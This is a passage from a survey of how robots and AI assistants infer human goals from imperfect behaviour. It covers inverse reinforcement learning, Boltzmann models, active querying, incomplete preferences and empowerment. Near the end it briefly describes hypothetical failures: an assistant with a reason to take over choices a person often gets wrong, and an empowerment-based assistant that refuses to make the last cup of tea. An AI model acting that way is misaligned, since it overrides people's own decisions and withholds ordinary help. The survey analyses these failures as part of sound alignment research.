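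The guarantee assumes that a correct model would identify a single θ, so it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. It also bounds the error in θ but not the harm that error causes, and Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) applies a stricter test by asking whether the inferred reward is still correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2022 paper as finding that it almost never is if the model of behaviour is wrong. For example, even with unlimited data, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. The woman who drinks coffee every evening out of habit doesn't meet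 this condition. This finding doesn't contradict the result of the less strict test, because an inferred reward can be incorrect but still close to the correct one.

### Mistakes that give the goal away

Treating a habit as random noise can leave a robot worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the woman prefers tea or coffee in the evening. It assumes that β = 1 and that her preferred drink is worth one point more than the other. After five evenings of coffee, it is 99.3% sure that she prefers coffee. If she prefers tea and drinks coffee out of habit, the robot would have done better to keep its even odds.

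Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same problem in simulations of people with systematic biases. A robot that treated these people as rational apart from random errors sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength, worked better than assuming random errors.

They also found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the robot models it correctly. A perfectly rational woman always chooses tea over coffee, whether tea is worth one point more or nine. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational woman chooses tea 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so the robot can infer how strong her preference is from how often she chooses coffee. In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays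 in lane whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who wants to go fast starts to pass on the right, which reveals that she cares about speed.

Chan and colleagues tested eight types of irrationality in 20 small random environments. For seven of them, a robot with a correct model of the person learned more at some degree of irrationality than it could from a rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Many other degrees of irrationality, especially extreme ones, made learning harder, so the results don't show that irrationality usually helps.

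The simulated people had known goals, which real people don't. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter checking a robot's inferences about real people would first have to infer the people's reward functions, and could make the same mistakes as the robot.

### Learning from people whose goals are known

One way round this is to collect behaviour on tasks where the goal is known, for instance because the experimenter assigned it. Shah and colleagues (2019) used such data to train a neural network to imitate the human planner. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the robot then looks for the reward function that would make this network produce the observed behaviour. The method works only in environments small enough to list every state. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues also tried to learn biases from several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without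 prior knowledge.

Supervised Reward Inference, the method that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, omits the planner and trains a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. One part of the network, f, turns a set of recordings T₁, …, T_N into a summary of the task. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward in any state S. Training minimizes the average error

E[L(g(S, f(T₁, …, T_N)), R(S))],

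where R(S) is the known reward and L measures how far the prediction is from it.

For example, suppose experimenters ask 100 people to make tea and 100 to make coffee, and 40 of the first group and 80 of the second open the coffee tin first. If serving tea earns a reward of 1 when tea is the goal and 0 otherwise, a network trained on squared error will learn to predict a reward of 40/120, or one third, for serving tea after someone opens the coffee tin first. This prediction doesn't require an explanation of why so many people who were making tea opened the tin.

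Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, their method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, whatever their quality.

The method needs people to behave the same way in training and in use, but an assistance game gives them a reason to change their behavior once they learn how the robot responds. If people notice that the robot brings tea whenever they touch the kettle, touching the kettle will take on a meaning it didn't have in the recordings. The method also needs training data from people whose goals are known. One way to get it is to assign the goals, but someone paid to make tea may act differently from someone who is thirsty, and the designer has to assume that the difference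 doesn't matter.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot can also protect itself by checking whether any of its candidate goals explains the behaviour well, and lowering its confidence in what it is learning if none does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. One way to lower confidence is to estimate β along with θ, so that behaviour the robot can't explain reduces its estimate of β.

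The woman in the earlier example orders medium coffees because a large one won't fit her cup. Suppose the robot assumes that she likes either big coffees or small ones, and that each step in size is worth one point. In either case, it would expect her to order a medium 4.7% of the time at β = 3 and a third of the time at β = 0. If the robot starts with even odds between these two values of β, three medium orders make β = 0 about 350 times as likely as β = 3.

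Suppose she then borrows a bigger cup and orders a large coffee. A robot that still assumed β = 3 would go from 50% to 99.8% sure that she likes big coffees. The robot that estimates β stays at about 50%, because her earlier orders suggest that its model doesn't explain her choices. It can then ask her or keep doing what she orders.

The robot can't learn from this check what is missing, or whether she is simply careless. The check also fails when a wrong explanation fits well, because the robot then has no reason to lower its confidence. A strong preference for coffee predicts the evening coffee habit perfectly, and Carey's robot, which confuses two different actions, predicts every order correctly.

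### Asking about what the teaching left out

People who demonstrate a task often neglect some part of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from the laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

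In their model, she chooses a route τ with probability proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) measures feature i of the route, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ says how much the feature matters to her, and βᵢ says how much attention she paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so a product near zero could mean either indifference or inattention. This is a small case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

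The robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which someone did or didn't attend to the feature. It then names the features it is unsure the person attended to and asks them to demonstrate again with those in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

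But a second demonstration may be no easier than the first. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows her two routes and asks which she prefers. It keeps what it learned about the features she taught well, discards its estimates for the ones she neglected, and assumes that apparently irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then picks the pair of routes whose comparison should teach it the most. With few questions, starting from these revised beliefs beat a standard method by up to 30.8% in simulation. In a study with people, revising the beliefs and explaining what to focus on each helped, and doing both helped more.

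Both methods need a list of features that includes everything that matters, and both use a language model to help select the relevant ones. If the selection leaves out something the person cares about, the robot won't ask about it. The explanation can also mislead the robot. When the robot asks her to focus on the distance to a bystander, it assumes that she ignores everything else. If she rejects a route because it passes too close to the stove, the robot will wrongly attribute the rejection to the route's distance from the bystander.

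### Changing the situation to learn more

If a robot's actions affect which choices a person faces, it can learn about her goal without asking her. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, the robot only has to learn by how much, and each minute of waiting loses her one point. If she chooses tea when it takes three minutes longer than coffee, but chooses coffee when tea takes five minutes longer, tea is worth between three and five points more to her.

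Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a robot that announces its policy before each round to a partner who knows the shared reward. They prove that if the partner always responds optimally and the robot can give the partner's actions any effects it chooses, a single well-chosen policy can reveal the whole reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which changes the best policy.

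In a simulated test, the partner moves a cart through a grid to collect three rewards, and the robot creates different mazes by choosing which two doors to unlock at a time. The robot learned much more from watching her in several mazes than from watching her repeatedly in the same one, even when she made Boltzmann errors and the robot didn't know β.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to such a robot. New mazes help it only because it assumes that she is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and no set of mazes can test that assumption. The robot's experiments don't hide anything from her, unlike the fake choice in Emmons and colleagues' cluster example. But they can inconvenience her, for example by delaying her tea to see how much she wants it, and few people would want an assistant that does this.

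### Choices that don't rank the options

Standard models assume that a person can always say which of two options is better, or that they are equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* questions this assumption. Suppose a woman can keep only her father's letters or her children's drawings, and can't compare them. If the robot makes her choose on ten occasions, she may pick each five times. The paper proves that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, since her choice may change from one occasion to the next.

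Under a Boltzmann model, her even split implies that the letters and the drawings have equal value. If someone then offers to frame the drawings, which adds one point to their value, the model with β = 1 predicts that she will choose them 73% of the time. But she may be as torn as before, because a frame doesn't make the drawings and the letters comparable.

The paper's remedy is to allow *incomplete preferences*, in which some pairs of options have no ranking. People who judge two answers from a chatbot usually have to pick one, so this would mean letting them say they can't compare the two. The robot then has less false information, but if it has to act when she isn't there, it needs another way to choose between the letters and the drawings. It would also have to distinguish someone who can't compare the options from someone who would rather not think about them.

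### Helping without guessing the goal

Even a perfect model of her mistakes would not remove the robot's reason to take over choices she often gets wrong, as in the earlier example of tasks A and B. Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion using planners and reward functions, and they note that their model cannot represent self-determination.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) describes an assistant that, instead of estimating θ, tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much her actions determine what happens next. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment. If two of four cupboards are locked and she can choose one of the other two to open, she has 1 bit. The assistant can raise this to 2 bits by unlocking the locked ones, without knowing what she is looking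 for.

Myers and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier empowerment methods on synthetic tests and also works in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. An empowerment-based assistant can't misread a person's goal, and it has no reason to take a decision away from them because they might choose badly.

But she doesn't always want more options. If she asks for a cup of tea and only one teabag is left, making the tea removes some of her options, so an assistant that only counted options might refuse. It would also give as much weight to a cupboard she never opens as to the one with the cups. And it would still need a model of her, because unlocking a cupboard adds no options for someone who can't reach it.
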